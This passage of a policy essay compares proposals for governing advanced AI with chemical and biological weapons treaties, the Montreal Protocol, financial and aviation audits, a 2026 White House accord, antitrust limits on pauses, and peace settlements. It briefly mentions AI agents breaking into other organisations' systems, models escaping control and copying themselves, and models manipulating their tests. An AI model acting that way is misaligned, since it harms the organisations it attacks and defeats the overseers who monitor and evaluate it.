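Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the BWC, and the contrast with the chemical treaty seems to support them. But inspectors deserve only part of the credit for the destruction of chemical stockpiles, because governments had declared those stockpiles, mostly by choice. Inspectors could not uncover what Assad hid, and Russia never declared the Novichok nerve agents that Soviet scientists had secretly developed. One of these poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. Since nobody has used challenge inspections, the CWC has in practice been a system for checking declared sites.

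Microbes are also easier to hide than chemical weapons. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, and making that much requires a sizeable plant and large deliveries of ingredients. A biological programme can start from a single vial, and it can destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it afterwards. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax. Nuclear inspectors can compare the plutonium that enters a plant with the plutonium that leaves, but this method doesn't work for microbes because they multiply.

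Biological inspections can work, however. In the 1990s UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes, and in July 1995 it admitted making biological weapons. The inspectors succeeded by counting an ingredient instead of the microbes. They also had greater powers than any BWC protocol would have given them, because the Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country.

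Inspectors with weaker powers would probably not have exposed Biopreparat on their own. But they would have made it more expensive and riskier to run, because the Soviet Union would have had to keep 50,000 workers away from them for almost twenty years.

### What a ban on dangerous AI would require

An AI ban would first need to define what it prohibits. A definition based only on purpose would cover deliberate misuse, such as training a model to design pathogens, but it would miss a company that built a superintelligence to cure cancer and lost control of it. The definition would therefore also have to cover what a system can do, whatever its maker intends.

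Capability is difficult to measure in advance, and testers can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. For this reason Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer to base the limit on training compute. They compare chips to the ingredients of chemical weapons, which have many innocent uses but are easier to track than the finished product. The CWC's reference to quantities would also be useful here, because a firm that said it only ran a customer-service chatbot would have trouble explaining 100,000 chips wired together for training.

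The duties would have to reach people as well as governments. The CWC requires each member to write the treaty's prohibitions into its criminal law. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), for example, applies to Indian citizens abroad and to the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies. Without a similar rule, an AI company could move a forbidden project to a subsidiary that rents chips in a country outside the treaty. Some proposals, including a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would also restrict certain kinds of research. In the Soviet case, two defectors revealed more than diplomacy had in fifteen years, which suggests protecting insiders who report violations.

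Inspectors would need access that did not expose *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. A stolen copy of the weights, like a stolen microbe, gives the thief nearly everything of value. Inspectors could use methods from managed access, such as choosing servers at random and running an agreed program that reported only whether a training run had exceeded the limit.

Other CWC methods would fail in a data centre. Staff at a chemical plant can turn off the computers and still let inspectors see the tanks and pipes, but in a data centre the inspectors need to examine the computers. Someone could also send a forbidden model out over a cable while the inspectors were recording lorries at the gate, and five days would give the owner ample time to erase the logs. An AI treaty would need records that the owner could not alter, and a duty to preserve them as soon as a challenge is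 made.

Finally, members would need a quick way to update the limits. The CWC allows changes to its schedules without a full treaty amendment. A proposal normally passes if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the proposal goes to a vote of all the members. After the Skripal poisoning in March 2018, members used this route to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The delay was tolerable because the general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use Novichok as a weapon.

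For AI, 27 months would be far too long. At the rate cited by Ho and colleagues, the cost of reaching a given level of performance would fall about thirteenfold in that time. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly and lower it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute. For instance, if a result that once took 10^25 FLOP now took 4 × 10^24, the panel could lower the threshold by 60%. Governments would have to trust the panel with a decision worth billions to their companies, and a state that wanted to race would have strong reason to question the panel's tests.

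### Banning the outcome or the steps towards it

A ban can forbid an outcome, as in "nobody may build superintelligence". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for such a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public supports building it. Such a rule is easy to explain and does not go out of date when algorithms improve. But a violation might become clear only once the system existed, when other states could have little or no time to respond.

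Discovering a violation late is less dangerous with chemical weapons than it would be with superintelligence. Assad hid part of his arsenal for over a decade, and Syrians suffered terribly as a result, but the weapons did not let him dominate other countries. A superintelligence might give its owner that power or escape human control, so an AI treaty would have to stop violators much earlier.

The alternative is to ban steps towards the outcome, such as training runs above a certain size. Inspectors could then act before anyone had built the dangerous system. But the limit would also stop some harmless projects, and it would need a safety margin because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Better algorithms would shrink that margin unless members kept lowering the limit.

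The CWC combines the two approaches, banning the weapon by purpose and using lists of chemicals to decide whom to inspect. An AI treaty could similarly ban superintelligence outright and set compute thresholds below that level for reporting, inspection and prohibition. A developer that found a way around the thresholds would still be breaking the law, and inspectors could act without first proving its intent.

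Even the chemical ban lets states make small amounts of the worst agents to test antidotes and protective equipment. AI safety researchers might ask for a similar exemption to study dangerous models in a monitored laboratory. The risk would be greater than with sarin, because a model that escaped could copy itself.

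## Rules for competing firms: the Montreal Protocol, financial blacklists and the White House accord

Companies openly sell and compete over some dangerous products. If one government restricts such a product at home, it may only hand the business to foreign rivals. Agreements on these products therefore apply similar rules in every country and put countries that stay out at a disadvantage. The best known is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Banking and aviation have systems that grade national regulators instead, and one proposal would do the same for AI. So far the leading American AI companies have only a voluntary accord, and they might break the law if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

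### How the Montreal Protocol ended CFC production

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would break down ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

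The Montreal Protocol limits each country's *consumption* of ozone-depleting chemicals, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 has consumed 90. Officials can calculate this from the records of a few chemical plants and the customs service, without counting the refrigerators that contain the chemicals. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got later deadlines.

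| Limit on CFC consumption | Industrial countries, 1987 plan | Industrial countries, 1992 plan | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989 | 1989 | 1999 |
| First cut | 20% from 1993 | 75% from 1994 | 50% from 2005 |
| Later cuts | 50% from 1998 | 100% from 1996 | 85% from 2007, 100% from 2010 |

The 1987 plan would have left half of the industrial countries' consumption in place. Members could tighten it quickly because the treaty has a procedure, called *adjustment*, for chemicals it already covers. If consensus fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the industrial and the developing countries. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Adding a chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

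Members also had to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993, and they soon restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it obeyed the treaty's limits. The penalty for staying out grew as more countries joined. Suppose a country gains $50 million a year by keeping CFCs and exports $100 million of refrigerators that contain them. If members buy 30% of those exports, the country loses $30 million by staying out, which is less than it gains, but once members buy 80%, it loses $80 million and is better off joining.

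China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, arguing that richer countries had caused the damage to the ozone layer. They joined after members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. For example, if a refrigerator factory spends $5 million on new equipment that saves it $1 million, the Fund can cover the other $4 million. Industrial and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the Fund's board. The Fund has approved more than $4 billion of projects.

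The limits also cost the companies little. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the revenue of DuPont, the largest producer, and DuPont could sell the replacements. It began to support international limits in 1986, when it expected the United States to restrict CFCs anyway and did not want its foreign competitors to remain unrestricted.

### How the atmosphere exposed a violation

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no CFC production. Atmospheric levels of CFC-11, which was used mainly to make insulating foam, should have kept falling steadily even as old foam leaked what it still held. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The measurements implied that somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year, increasing emissions by a quarter.

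Stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. A team led by Matthew Rigby used weather models to work out where that air had been, and in 2019 it traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of new emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The rest remained unexplained, partly because few stations were close enough to other industrial regions. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheaper.

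Chinese officials inspected foam factories, closed illegal workshops and prosecuted some of the owners. By 2019 global emissions of CFC-11 had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise, and eastern China accounted for much of the drop. The Montreal Protocol's members never formally declared China in breach and imposed no trade penalties.

China's government had little reason to protect a few foam makers once foreign scientists had exposed them, but it would have much more reason to protect a leading AI company that broke an agreement to overtake the Americans. The emissions had also continued for about five years before anyone published the discovery, a delay that was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers slowly.

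### Blacklisting countries and auditing their regulators

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 without a treaty, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. In a *peer review*, experts from other countries' ministries, regulators and police examine a country's laws, interview its officials and bankers for about two weeks, and judge whether the rules work in practice. FATF may put a country with serious gaps on a public "grey list" with a plan of reforms to complete. It puts the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, on a "black list" and calls on other countries to take protective measures.

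Banks do much of the enforcing, because dealing with a listed country requires extra checks and some banks decide the business is not worth the trouble. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Pakistan went on the grey list in 2018 and left in 2022 after completing 34 reforms.

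Financial blacklisting has changed laws more clearly than it has reduced crime. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of criminal money passing through the financial system. Large countries are also hard to blacklist. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but for years afterwards did not grant Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

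Aviation combines review and exclusion in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits the governments that have to enforce them. Its auditors check whether the national regulator has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a sound way of licensing pilots and aircraft, but they do not certify airlines. ICAO publishes the audit results.

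In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found that Thailand's regulator had not properly checked the airlines it licensed. Japan, South Korea and China soon restricted new flights by Thai airlines. In December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from adding American routes. Thailand created a new regulator and relicensed its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. The United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

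A regulator can do well in an audit and still miss a danger. The United States had long scored well in ICAO audits when its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

### Certifying countries to develop AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes applying this approach to AI. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards for national oversight and certify countries rather than companies or AI systems. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from countries that failed certification. They could also refuse to export inputs such as advanced chips to those countries. To be certified, a country could be required to enforce both restrictions itself.

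Suppose a government lets its companies release powerful models without testing them. The organisation's reviewers would find that it had no working licensing system and withhold certification. Its AI companies would lose their customers in member states, and so would a local carmaker whose self-driving cars used one of the untested models. Both would have reason to press their government for better regulation.

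This design protects secrets better than foreign inspections of laboratories, because reviewers would mostly examine the regulator, but this makes the design depend on the regulator's honesty and skill. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a country could pass its review while a military laboratory built the same dangerous system.

An import ban on AI would be hard to enforce. A border official can test a refrigerator for CFCs but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to design it. The members of the Montreal Protocol had the same problem with goods that were made using CFCs but didn't contain them, such as circuit boards that manufacturers had cleaned with CFCs. They considered banning imports of these goods from non-members, but concluded in 1993 that it was not feasible. For AI, the ban would probably have to focus on direct sales of AI services and on chips,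 which Belfield's non-proliferation scheme would also control.

Excluded countries might also set up their own club. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that when many institutions overlap, dissatisfied states can create alternative bodies that undermine the originals. If China failed an American-backed review, it could certify itself and its customers, and the import bans would then split the market in two without slowing AI development in either part.

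### The White House accord of September 2026

The United States has taken a much lighter approach to its own companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after a run of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. The accord states that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

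- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed

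The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Only the third layer involves anyone outside the company. An external auditor could still be useful, because a company that fails to notice an escaping agent may have written controls that it mostly doesn't apply. But the auditor judges only whether a company's own controls work, and the accord as reported sets no common limit on what a company may build. The reported terms also leave open who chooses the auditor, whether the findings become public and what happens to a company that fails. FATF also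 lacks legal force, but its listings are public and cost countries money. Nvidia could impose a similar cost by refusing to sell chips to a company with a bad audit, though the reported terms don't call for this.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Carnegie Endowment recounts that the Biden administration obtained voluntary safeguards from seven AI companies in July 2023, and the 2026 incidents happened anyway. The accord goes further by calling for outside auditors, but a company under commercial pressure can leave at any time, and no Chinese company has signed.

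### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Seventeen days before the accord, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown, which the accord does not include. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could break American antitrust law.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that agreements to limit output are a standard example of a *per se* violation and that a coordinated pause closely resembles one. Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument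 that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When one fails, its developer would stop work on it, and the others would stop developing similar models until somebody found a remedy. Felstead compares three versions of this scheme:

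| Arrangement | Legal risk | Assurance that rivals will stop |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, since there is no agreement | Low |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger a pause | Intermediate | Higher |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other | High | Potentially highest |

Promises, notifications and penalties would let rival companies trust each other to pause, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. Antitrust law therefore discourages companies from using them.

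Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) on 18 September. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, and did so largely on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay and the heads of the other three publicly agreed with it. They say a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. In a longer version of the story, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object only to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own.

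The plaintiffs first have to prove that an agreement existed. Public expressions of support are weak evidence of one, and OpenAI announced a large range of more capable and independent AI products on the day of the accord. But the suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because a company that loses an antitrust case pays triple damages. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $2 each a month for a year, they would lose $240 million, and the damages would be $720 million.

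Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. A waiver from regulators alone would not have stopped the subscribers from suing. The Supreme Court made clear in 1940 that approval by officials gives companies no antitrust immunity unless Congress has authorised it, so Trump's signature does not protect the accord's regular meetings either. Congress authorised such protection in the Defense Production Act. The government used the act in 2020 to sponsor an agreement among medical suppliers that gave them a defence against antitrust claims.

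The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said in a personal capacity that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption. He feared that the rules would keep new competitors out, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", and describes the exemption sought as broad. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

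Some senators had been more receptive. Earlier in the year they had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill while it was still under negotiation, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supports a bill to protect legitimate joint work on AI security risks.

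Most antitrust experts who answered questions for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a proposed plan. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the respondents, but Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise finds that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

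Guidance would be enough for companies that want to develop safety tests together or search each other's models for weaknesses, both of which an article in Lawfare recommends. It would protect a pause much less reliably, because a review letter does not bind private plaintiffs. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, DuPont and its competitors all cut their output on the same dates, which was lawful because their governments had ordered it.

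Amodei has since moved towards legislation, proposing principles for an AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. An American law would settle the domestic antitrust question but leave Chinese developers free to continue.

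### What binding rules for AI companies would require

International rules would first need a *chokepoint*, either a product that companies in uncooperative countries must get from cooperating countries or a market there that they must sell to. Chips are the best candidate for the product. Cooperating countries could also close their markets to AI services from countries without adequate rules. That would hurt a company that depends on foreign subscriptions, but not one that serves a large home market or a military customer. It also wouldn't affect models that anyone can download free, since these don't go through customs or bring in export revenue.

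Each country would also need a regulator with the power to stop a training run and staff who understand the technology. The United States would have trouble passing such a review, because no federal law obliges a company to act on a failed audit under the accord. China already has binding AI rules, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that their main purpose is to control information. Both leading countries would therefore have to change their own laws before they could credibly certify other countries' laws.

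Compensation would be far more expensive than it was for CFCs. DuPont gave up a small part of its business and had something else to sell. Frontier models are the core business of Anthropic and OpenAI. The $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September 2026 is several times what the Multilateral Fund has ever approved in total. A common limit would reduce the compensation needed, because each company could stop spending on a race that its rivals had also left, and all could keep selling their existing models.

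Finally, other countries would need a signal of cheating that the cheat does not control. CFC-11 drifted from China to instruments on Korean and Japanese islands, and no official could stop it. A secret training run emits nothing so distinctive, though electricity use, chip purchases and whistleblowers offer partial substitutes. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), who once chaired FATF's Risk Group, suggests that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a pause in specified work. These signs include unusual growth in computing, more AI research done by AI itself, and models that try to manipulate their tests. An outsider might notice the first from power lines and chip orders, but the other two appear mainly in a company's own records. Wagman accepts that evaluators inside American laboratories would not show Beijing that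 the Americans had stopped.

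## Peace settlements: Egypt and Israel, and the European Coal and Steel Community

Arms control limits weapons but usually does not address the dispute behind them. A peace settlement deals with what each side wants or fears from the other, such as the return of land or a secure supply of coal. It may also limit armed forces, but mainly to protect the rest of the agreement. Egypt and Israel signed such a settlement in 1979, and France and West Germany reached one in 1951 by putting their coal and steel under a shared authority. For a similar settlement, rivals in AI would have to agree on how the winner of the race may treat the loser.

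### Land for security in the Sinai

Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and Egypt attacked in 1973 to win it back. Egypt wanted its territory back and Israel wanted a buffer against Egyptian tanks, so a new border through the middle would have satisfied neither. The treaty that President Anwar Sadat and Prime Minister Menachem Begin signed on 26 March 1979 returned the whole peninsula to Egypt but kept most of Egypt's army out of the part nearest Israel.

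The treaty gave Israel three years to leave the Sinai. Within nine months of ratification, Israel had to withdraw behind a line running south from El Arish, on the Mediterranean coast, which returned about two-thirds of the peninsula to Egypt. Egypt then had a month to send an ambassador, according to the letters in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel-Egypt Peace Treaty* (1979). Israel left the rest of the Sinai in April 1982. These stages let each government see the other keep its commitments before making its next concession. But Israel's concession was harder to reverse, because it could retake the Sinai only by invading, while Egypt could recall its ambassador in a day, as it did later in 1982.

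An annex to the treaty divides the area into four zones.

| Zone | Location | Forces allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai | 22,000 Egyptian troops, with up to 230 tanks and 126 artillery pieces |
| B | Central Sinai | 4,000 Egyptian border troops with light weapons |
| C | Eastern Sinai, next to Israel | Egyptian civil police with light weapons, and international peacekeepers |
| D | A narrow strip inside Israel | 4,000 Israeli troops, with no tanks or artillery |

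The limits are very unequal, since Israel's zone is only a few kilometres wide and Egypt's three cover the whole Sinai. Egypt accepted the limits because it was getting the land back, which a treaty about weapons alone could not have offered. The lightly defended zones also give Israel time to call up its reserves, because Egyptian tanks would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of desert to reach the border.

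Observers must check the zones at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either party asks. The treaty assigned this work to the United Nations and barred either party from dismissing the UN personnel on its own, because Egypt had expelled UN peacekeepers shortly before the 1967 war. In May 1981 the Security Council failed to agree on sending a force. Egypt and Israel then created the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), according to its *Protocol*. The MFO says that fourteen states now supply its troops and that Egypt, Israel and the United States fund it equally. Its officers meet their Egyptian and Israeli counterparts every day and can report violations but not punish them.

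The United States acted as guarantor. President Jimmy Carter promised both leaders that the United States would consult them about any violation, fly monitoring missions, and arrange another force if the UN did not act. The United States did later arrange that force. Israel received further promises in a separate memorandum. The State Department's *Draft Memorandum of Agreement* committed the United States only to "consider" emergency supplies and a stronger American presence in the region. A handwritten edit also added the word "demonstrated" before "violations". The United States thus kept the right to judge whether Egypt had broken the treaty and what to do about it.

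American money made the terms easier to accept. Carter (1979), in *Egyptian-Israeli Peace Treaty Letter to the Speaker of the House*, requested a programme of $4.8 billion. Israel would get $800 million to replace its air bases in the Sinai and $2.2 billion in guaranteed loans for arms. Egypt would get $1.5 billion in similar loans and $300 million in economic aid. The United States also lengthened its earlier commitment to secure Israel's oil supply from five years to fifteen, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Both countries kept receiving large annual aid long after Israel left the Sinai, so each still risked losing that aid if it broke the treaty.

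Egypt and Israel fought four wars between 1948 and 1973 and have fought none since. Their treaty survived Sadat's assassination in 1981 and the presidency of Mohamed Morsi, whose Muslim Brotherhood had long opposed it. Israel's military strength and Egypt's alliance with Washington probably helped keep the peace too. The settlement was incomplete, because Begin and Sadat never finished the talks on Palestinian self-government that they had aimed to complete within a year.

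### Changing the limits by consent

The treaty lets the two governments change its military limits by agreement. When Israel left Gaza in 2005, they allowed 750 Egyptian border guards into part of Zone C, where the original terms permitted only police. MFO's *Our Mission* explains that observers check the guards' numbers, weapons and positions, and that the parties revised these terms in 2007, 2018 and 2021.

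Israel accepted much larger changes when Islamist militants became active in the Sinai. Egypt's forces there grew from 25,000 to 42,000 within a year, according to the German broadcaster DW, and Egypt let Israel carry out about 100 air strikes on its territory. Under rigid limits, Egypt would have had to break the treaty or leave the militants alone.

Informal consent also makes it hard to tell an agreed change from a violation. The Israeli think tank JISS complains that Israel approved most of Egypt's breaches only afterwards, and that Egypt restricted the observers' patrols on the pretext of protecting them. In August 2025, during the war in Gaza, Egypt sent about 40,000 troops to the Sinai, where the treaty allows about 26,000. RANE's *Is an Israel Egypt Conflict on the Horizon* (2025) reports that Israel cautiously coordinated on the troop increase. But Israeli officials objected to longer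 runways and to underground sites that could store missiles, though there was reportedly no evidence that they did.

Egypt replied that it had coordinated its deployments in advance, according to The Media Line's *Egypt Says Sinai Deployment Follows 1979 Treaty and Border Security Needs*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Tensions Simmer between Egypt, Israel over Border Military Deployment* reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked the Trump administration to press Egypt to reduce its forces. An analyst told DW that the observers regularly cite both countries for exceeding their limits.

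*Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation* (Orion, 2016) judged that the observers did their job effectively. The recent disputes make that judgement less certain, but both governments still say they want the treaty. *If they attack, there will be no Sinai* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Israeli minister warned that Egypt would lose the Sinai if it attacked, and that President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi responded by reaffirming the peace.

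### Versailles and the pooling of coal and steel

The Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War between Germany and the Allies, shows how a country can undermine disarmament when it does not want to keep the peace settlement. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until January 1927 and supervised the destruction of more than 30,000 artillery pieces. German officials obstructed the inspectors and hid weapons, while the army secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union.

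Germany had little reason to keep the terms once it could escape them. The treaty presented German disarmament as a first step towards limits on all countries, but the Allies never accepted comparable limits. France also lacked a dependable guarantor. The United States and Britain had promised in 1919 to defend it against a German attack, but the US Senate never approved the American promise, so the British one lapsed too. When Hitler openly reintroduced conscription in 1935 and sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland a year later, the Allies did not use force to stop him.

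Historians disagree about whether the treaty failed because its terms were too harsh or because the Allies were too unwilling to enforce them. Both explanations could be true, since a resented treaty needs more enforcement. The inspectors did have some effect, because Germany began large-scale rearmament only after they had left.

After the Second World War, France again tried to restrain Germany through external controls. The Allies capped West German steel production at 11.1 million tonnes a year, and an international authority decided how much coal and steel the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, had to export. West Germans resented these controls, and by 1950 the United States wanted German industry to recover. France risked losing its protection against German power and the Ruhr coal that its steelworks needed.

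On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under a common authority. Armies of the time needed both materials in huge quantities. Schuman argued that if neither government controlled its own supply, war between them would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty in 1951, and the European Coal and Steel Community began work the next year.

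A nine-member High Authority ran the Community and could decide by majority. Its members swore to take no instructions from their governments. The Authority could tax coal and steel production at up to 1%, lend money for new plants and block mergers. It could also demand information from companies, send officials to verify that information and fine companies that lied. In a shortage it could allocate supplies, and in a severe slump it could set production quotas if the council of member governments agreed. Companies and governments could challenge its decisions in a new court.

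The High Authority was weaker than the treaty suggested. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, it asked to impose quotas and the council refused. War also remained materially possible, because a government could have seized the mines and mills on its territory. But the Community made it much harder to divert steel to arms secretly, and it gave every member a regular say in its neighbours' industry.

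The historian John Gillingham credits the Community with taking the place of a peace treaty, though he thinks it largely failed in its economic aims. Alan Milward saw it as a practical bargain in which France secured access to German coal and West Germany regained equal standing. American troops in West Germany and both countries' fear of the Soviet Union also helped keep the peace. Unlike the Versailles inspectors, the High Authority applied the same rules to France as to Germany.

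### Promises about an AI advantage

For AI, the dispute to settle would be over what the leading country may do with its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper does not assume that AI will make the United States that dominant, since the fear that it will could be enough to make a rival strike first.

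Suppose two equally powerful states share influence worth 100 this year and 900 over all later years. If they keep dividing it evenly, each gets 500. A state that attacks now has an even chance of taking everything, but each side loses 200 by fighting, so an attacker can expect ½ × 1,000 − 200 = 300, and both states prefer peace.

If one of them will have overwhelming AI next year, however, it can then take the whole 900. Its rival would be left with only the 50 it receives this year, so the rival does better to attack now and expect 300. Even giving the rival all 100 this year would not prevent the attack. The leader would like to promise an even split, because war would leave it with only 300 too. But it would gain another 450 by breaking that promise next year, and the rival knows this. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*.

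Ukraine's experience shows that such promises can be broken. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, though it had never fully controlled them. Russia promised at the time to respect Ukraine's borders but seized Crimea twenty years later.

Patell and Guest consider several ways to make a promise of restraint more credible. A public pledge puts a country's reputation at stake, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need a good reputation. A sacrifice made now proves little, because an aggressive state would also make one to avoid being attacked before it was strong enough to dominate. *Escrow* is more promising. The United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. In the example, those assets would have to be worth more than 450. If AI made the later years ten times as valuable, the gain from breaking the promise would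 grow to 4,500, and collateral of 500 would no longer be enough.

A government's intentions may also change. Egypt kept the peace under very different leaders, but its reasons for doing so, including American aid, changed less than its leaders did. Chinese negotiators might remember that the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran under the next president. A promise would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's achievements as part of American state power.

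The strongest assurance would be to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Patell and Guest see this as a useful signal but not yet a guarantee, since users can often get models to break their rules and a rival could not rule out a secret model without those rules. A model that refuses to plan an attack on Chinese submarines might still invent a sensor that finds them. The guarantee would also have to cover every later model that AI helps to build. But locking in a value that firmly could prevent developers from correcting a dangerous mistake.

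Doubt about the future makes a settlement easier. In the example, waiting is worth 500 − 450p to the rival, where p is its estimate of the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. War is worth 300, so the rival prefers to wait if p is below about 44%. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 75% chance that the United States would then abuse it, p is 42%, just low enough for peace. Modest assurances might therefore be enough for now, particularly if the rival expects to catch up later.

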